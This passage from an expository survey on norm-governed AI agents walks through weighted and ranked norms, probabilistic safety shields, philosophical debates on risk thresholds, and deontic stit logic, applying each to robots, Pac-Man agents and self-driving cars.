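Their test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a home with two rooms and one human. The discount factor is 0.99, and the robot has up to four norms:

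| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In the simplest scenario, the robot's only duty is to clean. It cannot always meet this duty, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It sometimes stops cleaning to recharge, since a flat battery would prevent it from ever cleaning again.

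In the second scenario, the robot encounters a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room, the robot cleans that up in the meantime.

The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which also injures the human if they enter the room. The human has a 12.5 per cent chance of entering at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 · 40,000 = 5001. The robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

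In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, after which the call is still going on with a probability of 80 per cent. If the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass on the floor for ever, the cost is:

5 · 0.99 · 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

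That last choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the total penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is only 100. At 0.996, it would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead, even though each norm's importance is unchanged. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They consider using the average penalty per step instead, but then a temporary violation would not matter at all.

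The robot's choices are sensible, but partly because the researchers chose sensible weights. The method also requires the transition probabilities, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms.

### Strict priority

A designer may know that one norm matters more than another without being able to say how much more. In *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, Norman and colleagues ask the designer only for the relative severity of violations and use it to rank outcomes. They prove that this ranking has no cycles. With a cycle, every option might be worse than some other, leaving the agent no least bad choice.

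The ordered restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues also start from a ranking of norms. They keep the policies that do best on the highest-ranked norm, then narrow these to the ones that do best on the second, and so on, with the agent's ordinary task in last place. Neufeld and colleagues prove that at least one policy always remains, even when the norms conflict.

A test of this approach used the merchant's two norms, with the duty to reach the market by sunset ranked above the ban on dangerous areas. With only the ban, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it passed through the first dangerous area and reached the market before sunset. It avoided the second area, although the route through it had more resources.

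The program that computes the smallest sufficient weights gave 15.5 to the sunset norm and 57.5 to the ban on danger. It may seem odd that the less important norm has the larger weight. But as with the pacifist norms, each weight only has to outweigh the gain from a violation. A simplified version with round numbers and no discounting shows how this can happen. The merchant has three options:

- **Stay at home:** It earns nothing and misses the sunset deadline.
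- **Take the direct route:** It earns 40 points and enters one dangerous area.
- **Take the rich route:** It earns 90 points and enters two dangerous areas.

The ranking requires the merchant to take the direct route. Let d be the penalty for each dangerous area and m the penalty for missing the sunset deadline. The direct route is better than the rich one if 40 − d > 90 − 2d, so d must be above 50. It is better than staying at home if 40 − d > −m, so m must be above d − 40, which is just over 10 when d is just over 50. The deadline penalty can be small because the merchant is already rewarded for selling its goods at the market, while the danger penalty has to outweigh the extra 50 points on the rich route.

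The vacuum robot's weights, 200 against 1, are the designer's judgement of how much the norms matter. The merchant's designer expresses that judgement in the ranking instead, and the merchant's weights would change if wood became more valuable. Somebody who checked the merchant's penalties without seeing the ranking would probably conclude that its first duty was to avoid bandits.

### Softening the order

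An agent with strict priorities will sacrifice every lower norm for the smallest improvement on the highest one. The metric that Neufeld and colleagues use in their search for Pac-Man's penalties therefore allows some trade-offs:

metric = average score / maximum score + Σ bʳ · (1 − violations / maximum possible violations), summed over the norms

Here r is the norm's rank. More important norms have a larger r, and two norms can share a rank. The base b determines how strict the order is, from counting all norms equally when b is 1 to reproducing a strict ranking when b is large enough.

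Neufeld and colleagues chose b = 10. The "hungry" duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 has rank 2, so its weight is 10² = 100. The vegetarian ban on eating the orange ghost has rank 1, so its weight is 10. One more hungry violation per 100 games lowers the metric by 100 · 0.01 = 1. Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost at most twice per game, so eating 20 fewer orange ghosts in 100 games raises the metric by 10 · 0.2 / 2 = 1. One hungry violation therefore counts as much as eating 20 orange ghosts, and with b = 50 it would count as much as eating 100.

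The table shows the results for three sets of norms in which the hungry norm is the most important. In the "vegan" set, Pac-Man cannot comply fully because it must eat a ghost and must not eat any. The best it can do is eat exactly one per game. The "missed turn" set adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. In the "vegetarian" set, Pac-Man can meet both norms by eating the blue ghost.

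| Other norms | Algorithm | Games in which Pac-Man violated the hungry norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| Vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Vegan, missed turn | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |
| Vegan, missed turn | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89.4% |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86.4% |

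With PPO, Pac-Man handled the vegan conflict almost perfectly. It ate more than one ghost in only 5.6 per cent of games, and in 1.6 per cent it broke both norms by eating a ghost and still missing the deadline.

DQN did even worse than the 40.6 per cent suggests. Pac-Man ate at most 0.09 ghosts per game, so it met its duty in at most about 9 per cent of games. In about half of the games, it ate no ghost but never reached a score of 100, so the deadline never arrived. The conflict is probably not to blame, since DQN did much better when the missed turn made the norms more complicated. That set had its own search for penalties, whereas for the vegan set DQN used penalties chosen for PPO.

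To see how much b matters, Neufeld and colleagues worked out which of the penalties they had already tried for the vegetarian set would be rated best by the metric at other values of b. A higher b led to slightly fewer hungry violations and many more vegetarian ones. This supports a softer order, but the search was noisy. When they trained new agents with an alternative set of penalties, DQN did better on both norms, with 7.8 per cent hungry violations and 0.05 orange ghosts per game. Those penalties should have received the better rating at b = 10. They probably didn't because the search trained only five policies per candidate, so luck in training affected the ratings.

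### When the norms have different authors

A single ranking is harder to justify when the norms come from people who disagree. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose to settle such conflicts by argument. In their example, a smart home's air sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. There are five arguments:

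- **A (parents):** Smoking is bad behaviour, so the house must alert the parents. Once it has, it must not alert the police.
- **B (the law):** Smoking marijuana is illegal for a minor, so the house must alert the police.
- **C (the manufacturer):** The house should do good to its customers, so it must not report them unless the law requires it.
- **D (the teenager):** If the purpose is medical, it does not follow that the behaviour is illegal.
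- **E (observation):** The purpose is recreational.

E defeats D, while B conflicts with both A and C. The judge that Alcaraz uses to train taxis would accept only E and leave A, B and C undecided. Liao and colleagues instead look for maximal sets of arguments that are free of conflict and can answer every attack. The two such sets are {B, E}, which leads to calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which does not.

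To choose between them, the system compares the values that the arguments promote. The ranking in the example is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and, last, health. The police set promotes legality and health, and the other set promotes everything except legality. Liao and colleagues consider two ways of comparing such sets:

- **Democratic principle:** One set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything, so the house calls the police.
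- **Elitist principle:** One set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

Whether the house calls the police may therefore depend on a technical choice that parents and legislators probably haven't considered. The method also requires the values to be ranked in advance, and much of the stakeholders' disagreement is about how to rank them.

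The later version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao and colleagues, 2023), relies less on ranking. If the stakeholders' separate arguments do not settle what to do, the system combines their norms, which together may support a conclusion that no single stakeholder's norms support. If that also fails, the system applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context. For example, the system in a house might give precedence to the law in one kind of case and to the family in another.

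Alcaraz objects that such reasoning works poorly in large and uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear. The smart home does not have this problem because it makes a single decision with known results.

### Permitted, or still a violation?

In defeasible deontic logic, whether a norm still holds when the agent acts against it depends on how the conflict arose. If a stronger duty obliges Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost, that duty defeats the vegan rule against eating ghosts, so eating the ghost is permitted and the supervisor reports no violation. If Pac-Man eats the ghost because he is trapped, the prohibition still holds and the supervisor reports a violation.

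Kasenberg and Scheutz state the principle that when two obligations conflict, the agent is permitted to break the weaker one, but their algorithm still penalizes the agent for suspending it. Restraining bolts also penalize every violation, however good the reason. These penalties give the agent an incentive to break the weaker norm as little as possible, which is why Pac-Man usually stopped after eating one ghost.

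In the smart home example, choosing {B, E} rejects all of argument A, including the duty to alert the parents, even though the house could alert both them and the police. Liao and colleagues treat A as a single argument to simplify the example. If its steps were represented separately, the house could keep the duty to alert the parents and drop only the ban on calling the police.

Whether a duty applies after a violation depends on how the engineer writes its trigger. In the "missed turn" norms, the trigger is eating a ghost, so Pac-Man must stand still even when it ate the ghost to meet a higher duty. It learned to do so, failing about three times per 1000 games with PPO and never with DQN. If the trigger were a violation of the vegan rule, and the engineer had let the hungry norm defeat that rule, Pac-Man would not have to stand still. Similarly, if an engineer thinks the rescuer who misses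 dinner to save a drowning child should still apologise, the trigger for the apology has to be the missed dinner, because the rescuer has not violated the promise in a logic where the rescue defeats it.

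## When an action violates a norm only with some probability

Ranking violations helps only if the agent knows which norms each action would violate. In an MDP it often can't know this, because an action determines only the probabilities of its outcomes. When Pac-Man moves towards a scared ghost, he eats it only if it turns his way. The constitutive norm counts the move as eating the ghost even though he may not eat it, and someone still has to decide how much risk of violating a norm is acceptable.

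Researchers have tried forbidding any action that might reasonably lead to a violation, limiting the expected number of violations, limiting the probability that any violation happens, and comparing each action's risk with that of the safest action available.

### Four rules for risky actions

Neufeld and colleagues' original supervisor follows the cautious rule. The rule needs no probabilities, but it treats a 25 per cent risk of a violation like a certain one. It also forbids some harmless moves. The supervisor has the ghosts' positions but not their directions, so it stops Pac-Man from following a ghost that is moving away down a corridor.

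Classical shields apply this caution to the agent's whole future, which can leave the agent little freedom. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested one on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, their greedy agent had a 12.5 per cent chance of falling into the pit. The classical shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices.

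A constrained MDP gives the agent a budget for violations. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy:

expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the budget. A budget can lead to different behaviour from a penalty. Under a penalty, the park robot either always crosses the lawn, with 4/3 discounted violations, or always takes the path, with none. With a budget of 2/3, its best policy is to cross with probability 5/11 each time it is loaded. This policy's value is 6.4, halfway between the values of always crossing and never crossing. The budget therefore lets the robot break the rule on purpose, as long as it does not do so too often.

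Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, limit the probability that a violation ever happens. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital and has to avoid a children's playground. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of taking the drone in the wrong direction, so a duty to avoid the playground with certainty might be impossible to meet. They write the duty with a PCTL formula:

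Pr≥0.75[¬◇playground]

The drone must stay out of the playground in at least 75 per cent of its possible flights. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, each step along the playground's edge has a 10 per cent chance of ending inside. Two such steps carry a total risk of 19 per cent, which is within the 25 per cent limit, but three carry 27 per cent.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a constrained MDP discounts later costs, whereas their formula does not, so entering the playground at step 200 matters as much as entering it at step 1. But the formula only distinguishes flights with a violation from flights without one, so it gives the drone no reason to leave the playground once it has entered.

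The relative rule comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their shield allows action a in state s if:

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows only the safest actions when the threshold δ is 1, actions up to twice as risky as the safest one when δ is 0.5, and every action when δ is 0. Jansen and colleagues chose this relative limit because it always allows the safest action, while an absolute limit can leave the agent with no action in a dangerous state.

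The shield uses only the risk of a violation within the next ten steps. Over an unlimited future, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, in which case the shield would block nothing. Errors in the model also accumulate over time.

In the Pac-Man tests, the violation was being caught by a ghost. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, because looking ten steps ahead could not keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The agents were still learning, so these figures don't show how much the shield would help a trained one.

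### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the park robot has to choose between two routes. On the bridge, it has a 10 per cent chance of bumping into one person. By the school gate, it has a 2 per cent chance of tipping over and hitting ten people, which counts as ten violations. The table shows what each rule permits, with limits chosen for illustration.

| Rule | Bridge | School gate |
|---|---|---|
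| Cautious | forbidden | forbidden |
| At most 0.15 expected violations | permitted (0.1) | forbidden (0.2) |
| At most a 5% chance of any violation | forbidden (10%) | permitted (2%) |
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | forbidden | permitted |

Of these rules, only the limit on expected violations takes into account how many people the robot might hit. The cautious rule forbids both routes, so the supervisor has to fall back on comparing violations. Neither the supervisor's original score nor its later violation count includes probabilities.

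Whether the relative rule permits an action also depends on the other options. If the school gate closes, the bridge becomes the safest route and the shield permits it, although the bridge is no safer than before. If a completely safe route opens, the lowest risk is zero and the shield blocks both other routes for any δ above 0. Heck and colleagues found that Jansen's shield allowed no risky choices in their experiments, however they set δ, because all their test environments had a safe policy.

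### From single steps to a whole policy

The cautious and relative rules apply to one action at a time, but small risks add up over many actions, as they did for the robot that sometimes strayed onto the grass. With a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the agent could risk only about 0.01 per cent at each step.

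Because the relative shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, a series of bad choices can still make a violation very likely, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. They considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but a shield with an absolute limit on the risk calculated that way could leave the agent with no permitted action.

A shield with a memory could add up the risks the agent has already taken. But even such a shield can't always enforce a limit on the probability of a violation while leaving alone every policy that stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent, and a coin toss sends an agent into the left or the right room, where it can obey a norm or violate it. A policy that violates the norm in only one of the rooms stays within the limit. To leave all such policies alone, the shield must allow the violation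 in each room, because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other one. But then it also allows a policy that violates the norm in both rooms, and so is certain to violate it.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the probability of a violation strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every compliant policy unchanged. With a limit of 0, a classical shield does both.

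Their own shields guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, but they take away some of the agent's freedom. The online version starts by allowing only the safest choices. After each episode, it reviews the choices the agent tried to make and adds one to the permitted set if even the riskiest policy this would allow stays within the limit. The table shows the results for a greedy agent in a power-management task, where the agent must serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The relative shield in the table is a variant that limits the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

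| Limit on risk | Classical: risk | Classical: choices allowed | Relative: risk | Relative: choices allowed | Online: risk | Online: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 0% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 6.2% | 87.0% |

The relative shield blocked no actions, and the agent's risk remained far above every limit. The online shield kept the risk within the limits, but it needs a complete model of the environment, and which actions it allows depends on the order in which it evaluates them. In the coin example, it would allow the violation only in the room where the agent first tried it.

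### The car that stays in the garage

Agents that give a norm strict priority have the opposite problem. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can drive its passenger to the destination or stay in the garage. If the risk of a collision is one in a million on the road and zero in the garage, strict priority keeps the car in the garage, however urgent the trip is. Pac-Man stood still in the full maze for the same reason.

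Neufeld and colleagues conclude that there must be some margin for error, and use their softened priority metric to provide it. A designer could also cap the value of the norm objective, as thresholded lexicographic selection allows. Both solutions require the designer to choose a number. With a cap of −0.001, for example, the car would treat any trip with fewer than 0.001 expected collisions as no worse than staying at home.

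### The two skiers

Moral philosophers face the same choice if they hold that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If any risk of doing so is unacceptable, courts can never convict anybody. If the ban applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it almost never applies. The natural compromise is to apply the ban when the probability of innocence is above a threshold of, say, 10 per cent.

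Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to such thresholds with an example of two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. You ought to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 9 per cent chance of being unaware. You ought to shoot each skier. But if you shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so you ought not to do so. This violates the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.

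One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts, so that shooting one skier uses up most of the permitted risk. A limit on a whole policy works the same way. Huemer objects that a court system that tries millions of people would exceed any sensible limit, even if it convicted only on overwhelming evidence. If each juror had a personal limit instead, the evidence needed to convict a defendant would depend on which other trials the jurors had sat on. This objection is weaker for a single robot, because one designer can plan its whole policy in advance. It applies again to a fleet of robots, because the designer has to decide whether they share one limit or each have their own.

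Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups of them. Each skier has only a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, so you wrong neither by shooting. The 17 per cent chance that at least one is innocent applies to the pair, not to either skier. For a robot, this would mean a separate limit for each person it might harm.

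Huemer uses an example to argue against limits of this kind. Suppose either of two acts would end a war and save many more lives than it took. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. But the soldier may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent.

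Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies that the threshold should apply to each choice separately. You may shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, as long as you also had the option of shooting only one, whichever one that was. If your only options are to shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 17 per cent risk, so you may not shoot. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

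To support this, he imagines a thousand people who each take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Each seems to act permissibly, although the chance that at least one innocent person will die is 99.996 per cent. He then changes the case in small steps. One person takes all the risks over a lifetime, then takes them all at once, then presses one button that has the same effect, and finally has only that button available. Anyone who accepts every step has to permit an act that is almost certain to kill an innocent person. Tarsney does not accept the last step, which replaces a thousand separate choices with a single one.

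Huemer avoids the problem by giving every moral reason a finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability that the reason applies. The penalties in the restraining bolts and the vacuum robot work in much the same way. But then a large enough benefit can justify any violation, which absolutists deny.

### Beliefs and attempts

Jan Broersen's probabilistic stit logic, published in 2011, deals with what an agent believes and tries to do, whereas the approaches discussed so far take probabilities from a model of the environment and use norms about outcomes.

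In ordinary stit logic, an agent sees to it that something happens only if its action guarantees it. Pac-Man does not see to it that he eats a ghost if the ghost might still turn away, so a ban on seeing to it that he eats a ghost would permit nearly every risky move. Broersen adds a minimum probability to the stit operator. A norm could then forbid an agent from seeing to it, with a probability of at least 0.2, that somebody gets hurt. The probabilities are the agent's beliefs about what other agents will do at the same moment.

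Broersen also defines an attempt as taking the action that, according to those beliefs, has the best chance of bringing something about. A poor marksman who fires at somebody is attempting to hit them, even if the chance of success is only 2 per cent. A rule with a 5 per cent limit on risk would permit that shot, but a norm against attempts would not. The same distinction applies to the park robot, which crosses the lawn on purpose whenever its budget allows. But the definition ignores motives, so Pac-Man could count as trying to eat a ghost when he only wants the food pellet in front of it.

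An agent may also be unsure about its current situation, for example because its sensors are unreliable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a shield for this that has no cut-off. It multiplies the probability that the policy gives to each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a policy gives the lawn a probability of 80 per cent and the path 20 per cent. If the lawn has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the path is certainly safe, the new policy gives the lawn a probability of two thirds. The shield makes risky actions less likely, but the agent may still take a large risk.

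### Choosing the limit

A limit on the probability of a violation means little unless it states the period it covers. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a sensible specification for an autonomous taxi might limit the probability of a collision to 0.5 per cent. If that were the risk on each trip, a taxi that made 20 trips a day would have a 9.5 per cent chance of a collision each day. A 0.5 per cent limit over a year of driving would be much stricter.

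It is also hard to justify any particular number. Tarsney asks why a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable when 28 per cent is not, and is one of the few to derive a threshold from a more general principle. In his example, you have tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He compares the two options by asking how likely each is to turn out at least as well as any given outcome:

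| At least as good as | Paint | Go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |
| enjoying the game with no promise broken | 50% | 50% |
| painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |

The table assumes a 50 per cent chance that you made the promise. Painting is then at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some, so going to the game would be irrational. If the chance of a promise is 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the middle level and painting has only a 49 per cent chance, so the argument no longer rules out the game. The threshold is therefore 50 per cent. Tarsney concedes that this seems far too lenient for serious wrongs, such as punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles.

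Finite weights also imply a probability threshold, which varies with what is at stake. The vacuum robot has a weight of 200 for damage to itself and 40,000 for injury to a person. In a single decision between certain damage to itself and a risk of injury to a person, it would accept the damage only if the probability of injury exceeded 200/40,000, or 0.5 per cent. Because the threshold is the ratio of these two weights, anyone who disagreed with it would know which weights to dispute.

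An agent can evade even an agreed limit by describing the risk differently. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that rules for ignoring small probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a robot ignores risks below 1 per cent and has a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting each of five people. Considered separately, all five risks can be ignored. But if only one of those accidents can happen at a time, the robot's chance of hitting somebody is 2.5 per cent, which is above the limit.

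The engineer usually sets the limit, often with the agent's performance in mind. Jansen and colleagues propose lowering δ whenever the agent stops making progress on its task, and restoring it once progress resumes. This may be reasonable in Pac-Man, where only the player bears the risk. For a taxi, it would expose other road users to more danger whenever the safety rule delayed a passenger. Those road users have a stronger claim than the engineer to decide how much danger is acceptable.

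## Deriving an agent's obligations from its utilities

In the approaches described so far, someone decides what the agent must do, and an engineer builds that rule into the agent's reward or its list of permitted actions. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas also work in the opposite direction, deriving the obligations implied by the rewards an agent already has.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive an agent's obligations from its utilities because a reward function is a collection of numbers, and a designer who reads it can't easily tell what the trained agent will try to bring about. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) gives the example of a nurse robot. The designer confirms that the robot ought to help a patient, but she might be surprised to find that it also ought to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 40 per cent. "Ought" here describes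 what the robot does when it collects as much reward as it can.

### Moments, histories and actions

Stit logic represents time as a tree. Each point in the tree is a moment, and each complete branch, from the root into the unlimited future, is a history. Many histories pass through the same moment because the future is open. An agent's action rules out some of these histories but can't select a single one, because which of the remaining histories occurs depends on chance and other agents. Stit logic therefore treats an action as the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it.

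Suppose a car wants to change lanes, and a driver in the next lane may or may not brake to let it in. There are four histories:

- h₁: The car merges and the driver brakes.
- h₂: The car merges and the driver does not brake.
- h₃: The car waits and the driver brakes.
- h₄: The car waits and the driver does not brake.

The action "merge" is the set {h₁, h₂}, and "wait" is {h₃, h₄}.

An agent α sees to it that A if A is true in every history that its action leaves open. Logicians write this as [α cstit: A], where the "c" stands for the logician Brian Chellas. By merging, the car sees to it that it enters the next lane. It doesn't see to it that the driver brakes, because he doesn't brake in h₂.

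Under this definition, the car sees to it that two and two make four, whatever it does. The deliberative version, [α dstit: A], excludes such cases by also requiring A to be false in at least one history through the current moment. A car sliding on ice towards an unavoidable collision sees to the collision under the first definition but not under the deliberative one.

### Horty's definition of ought

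The philosopher John Horty added values to this picture in a book published in 2001. Every history gets a number, and an agent's obligations follow from those numbers. Horty's theory is called dominance act utilitarianism. If a "circumstance" is one combination of choices by all the other agents, the definition has three steps:

1. Action K′ is at least as good as K if, in every circumstance, each history in K′ is worth at least as much as each history in K. It dominates K if, in addition, K is not at least as good as K′.
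2. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
3. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose the four histories have these values:

| Action | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 4 | 5 |

Merging is better if the driver brakes, and waiting is better if he doesn't. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal, and the car has no duty to merge and no duty to wait. If waiting were worth −2 instead of 5 when the driver doesn't brake, merging would be better in both cases, and the car would have a duty to merge.

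Permission here is weak, meaning that A is permitted if the agent has no obligation to see to it that A is false. With the values in the table, merging and waiting are both permitted for the car.

Horty also defines conditional obligations. To find what the car ought to do given B, one compares only the histories in which B is true. This resembles how Hansson and Lewis rank worlds, but here the options are actions that an agent can take.

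### Obligations for self-driving cars

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies Horty's logic to a car stuck behind a slower one. The car can stay in its lane or pass by entering the oncoming lane. Every history in which it stays is worth more than every history in which it passes, so it ought to stay. If it passes anyway, it reaches a new moment with new options. The best histories from that moment are those in which it returns to its lane, so it ought to return within two time steps.

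The second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation that nobody had to write down. It doesn't contradict the first duty because the two hold at different moments. It gives an agent that has broken a rule the instruction that Hansson and Lewis's conditional could not provide.

The new duty comes only from the values, not from the old duty. For example, if you ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, then you ought to go tomorrow, provided that staying away today was an optimal action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Ethics*. If staying away was itself a violation, the inference can fail, and tomorrow's duty depends on how the values rank tomorrow's options.

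Obligations can also appear by accident. If every history in which the car stays in its lane uses little energy, the car also ought to save energy, even if nobody thought about energy when assigning the values.

The main case study is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of the six rules and found the other two too vague. One of the four rules is that right of way is given, not taken. Under their first translation, a car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed unless all the others have given way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, it can satisfy this formula only if all the others give way, so it would have a duty to make them do so.

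In the replacement formula, a car without the right of way does not proceed. This is meant to be more passive, but it is logically equivalent to "the car has the right of way or does not proceed", so the same inference still applies to a car that can't stop.

They also object to the RSS principle that a car is responsible only for accidents in which it is involved. By braking repeatedly, for example, a car can lead the driver behind it to brake and be hit by a third car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read RSS as allowing the car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident. In the logic of deliberative stit, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

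[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]] ≡ [α dstit: A]

RSS would then allow cars to cause accidents between others. The equivalence is sound, but it covers only accidents that the car's action guarantees. Repeated braking usually only makes an accident more likely, in which case the car doesn't see to the accident in this logic.

### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program to find out which obligations a system has. It takes a model of a car in which each transition has a weight, and computes the highest and lowest values of the histories that can follow each action. It discards an action only if the action's best outcome is worse than another action's worst, then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee the formula being tested as an obligation.

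Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their approach on a controller for entering, using and leaving a highway. In the first model, another driver can hit the car in almost any state. The car has no obligation to avoid a collision, even at the next step, because no action guarantees that it will. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group of drivers. That is reasonable, but an engineer still needs to know how hard the car should try to avoid them.

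In the second model, the other driver avoids collisions except when he drives aggressively and the car does not yield, so yielding guarantees safety at the next step. The table shows what the program found for the state where the car chooses whether to yield.

| | Weights favour yielding | Weights favour not yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | yes | no |
| Permission not to wait for the right of way | no | yes |
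| Permission to make sure that it does not wait | no | yes |

RSS is supposed to permit assertive driving (the first permission) but not aggressive driving (the second). Here the car has either both permissions or neither. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated the rule about assertive driving as an obligation not to wait for a perfect gap. They later changed it to a permission so that a car could still choose to wait.

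They also wanted an ambulance to be permitted, but not obliged, to leave the highway early. It had this permission in the first model. In the second, they made careful cruising the best action, which kept the ambulance on the highway for at least one more step, and the permission could disappear. They call this an ethically difficult position because an ambulance may need to leave early.

### Adding probabilities

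Dominance leaves many choices open because it ignores how likely each circumstance is. In the merging example, suppose the driver brakes with a probability of 0.8. The expected values are then:

merge: 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 0 = 8

wait: 0.8 · 4 + 0.2 · 5 = 4.2

By this standard, the car ought to merge. It ought to wait instead if the probability of braking falls below 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

Expected act utilitarianism (EAU), which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022, keeps Horty's definition of ought but counts an action as optimal if no other has a higher expected value. If the agent faces further choices later, the calculation assumes that it will make the best ones:

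Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′), summed over the moments m′ that can follow action K

The maximum runs over the actions K′ available at m′. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], if every action with the highest Q guarantees A.

Their worked example has two moments. At the first, the agent chooses between K₁ and K₂. Action K₂ leads to a history worth 10 or one worth 5, with equal probability. K₁ leads to a second moment, where the agent chooses between K₃, which is certain to be worth 7, and K₄, which is worth 8 with a probability of 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The calculation starts from the later choice:

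1. Q(K₃) = 7 and Q(K₄) = 0.7 · 8 + 0.3 · 4 = 6.8, so K₃ is optimal at the second moment.
2. Q(K₁) = 7.0, because K₁ leads to the second moment for certain and the agent then takes K₃.
3. Q(K₂) = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 5 = 7.5, so K₂ is optimal at the first moment.

A proposition B is true in both histories of K₂, so the agent ought to see to it that B. Another proposition, H, is true only in the history worth 10, so the agent can't have a duty to ensure H, but it ought to ensure that H has a probability of at least 0.5. EAU can express this probabilistic obligation because the formula inside the obligation comes from PCTL. If the agent takes K₁ instead, it no longer has a duty to bring about B, because K₃ is then optimal and B is false there.

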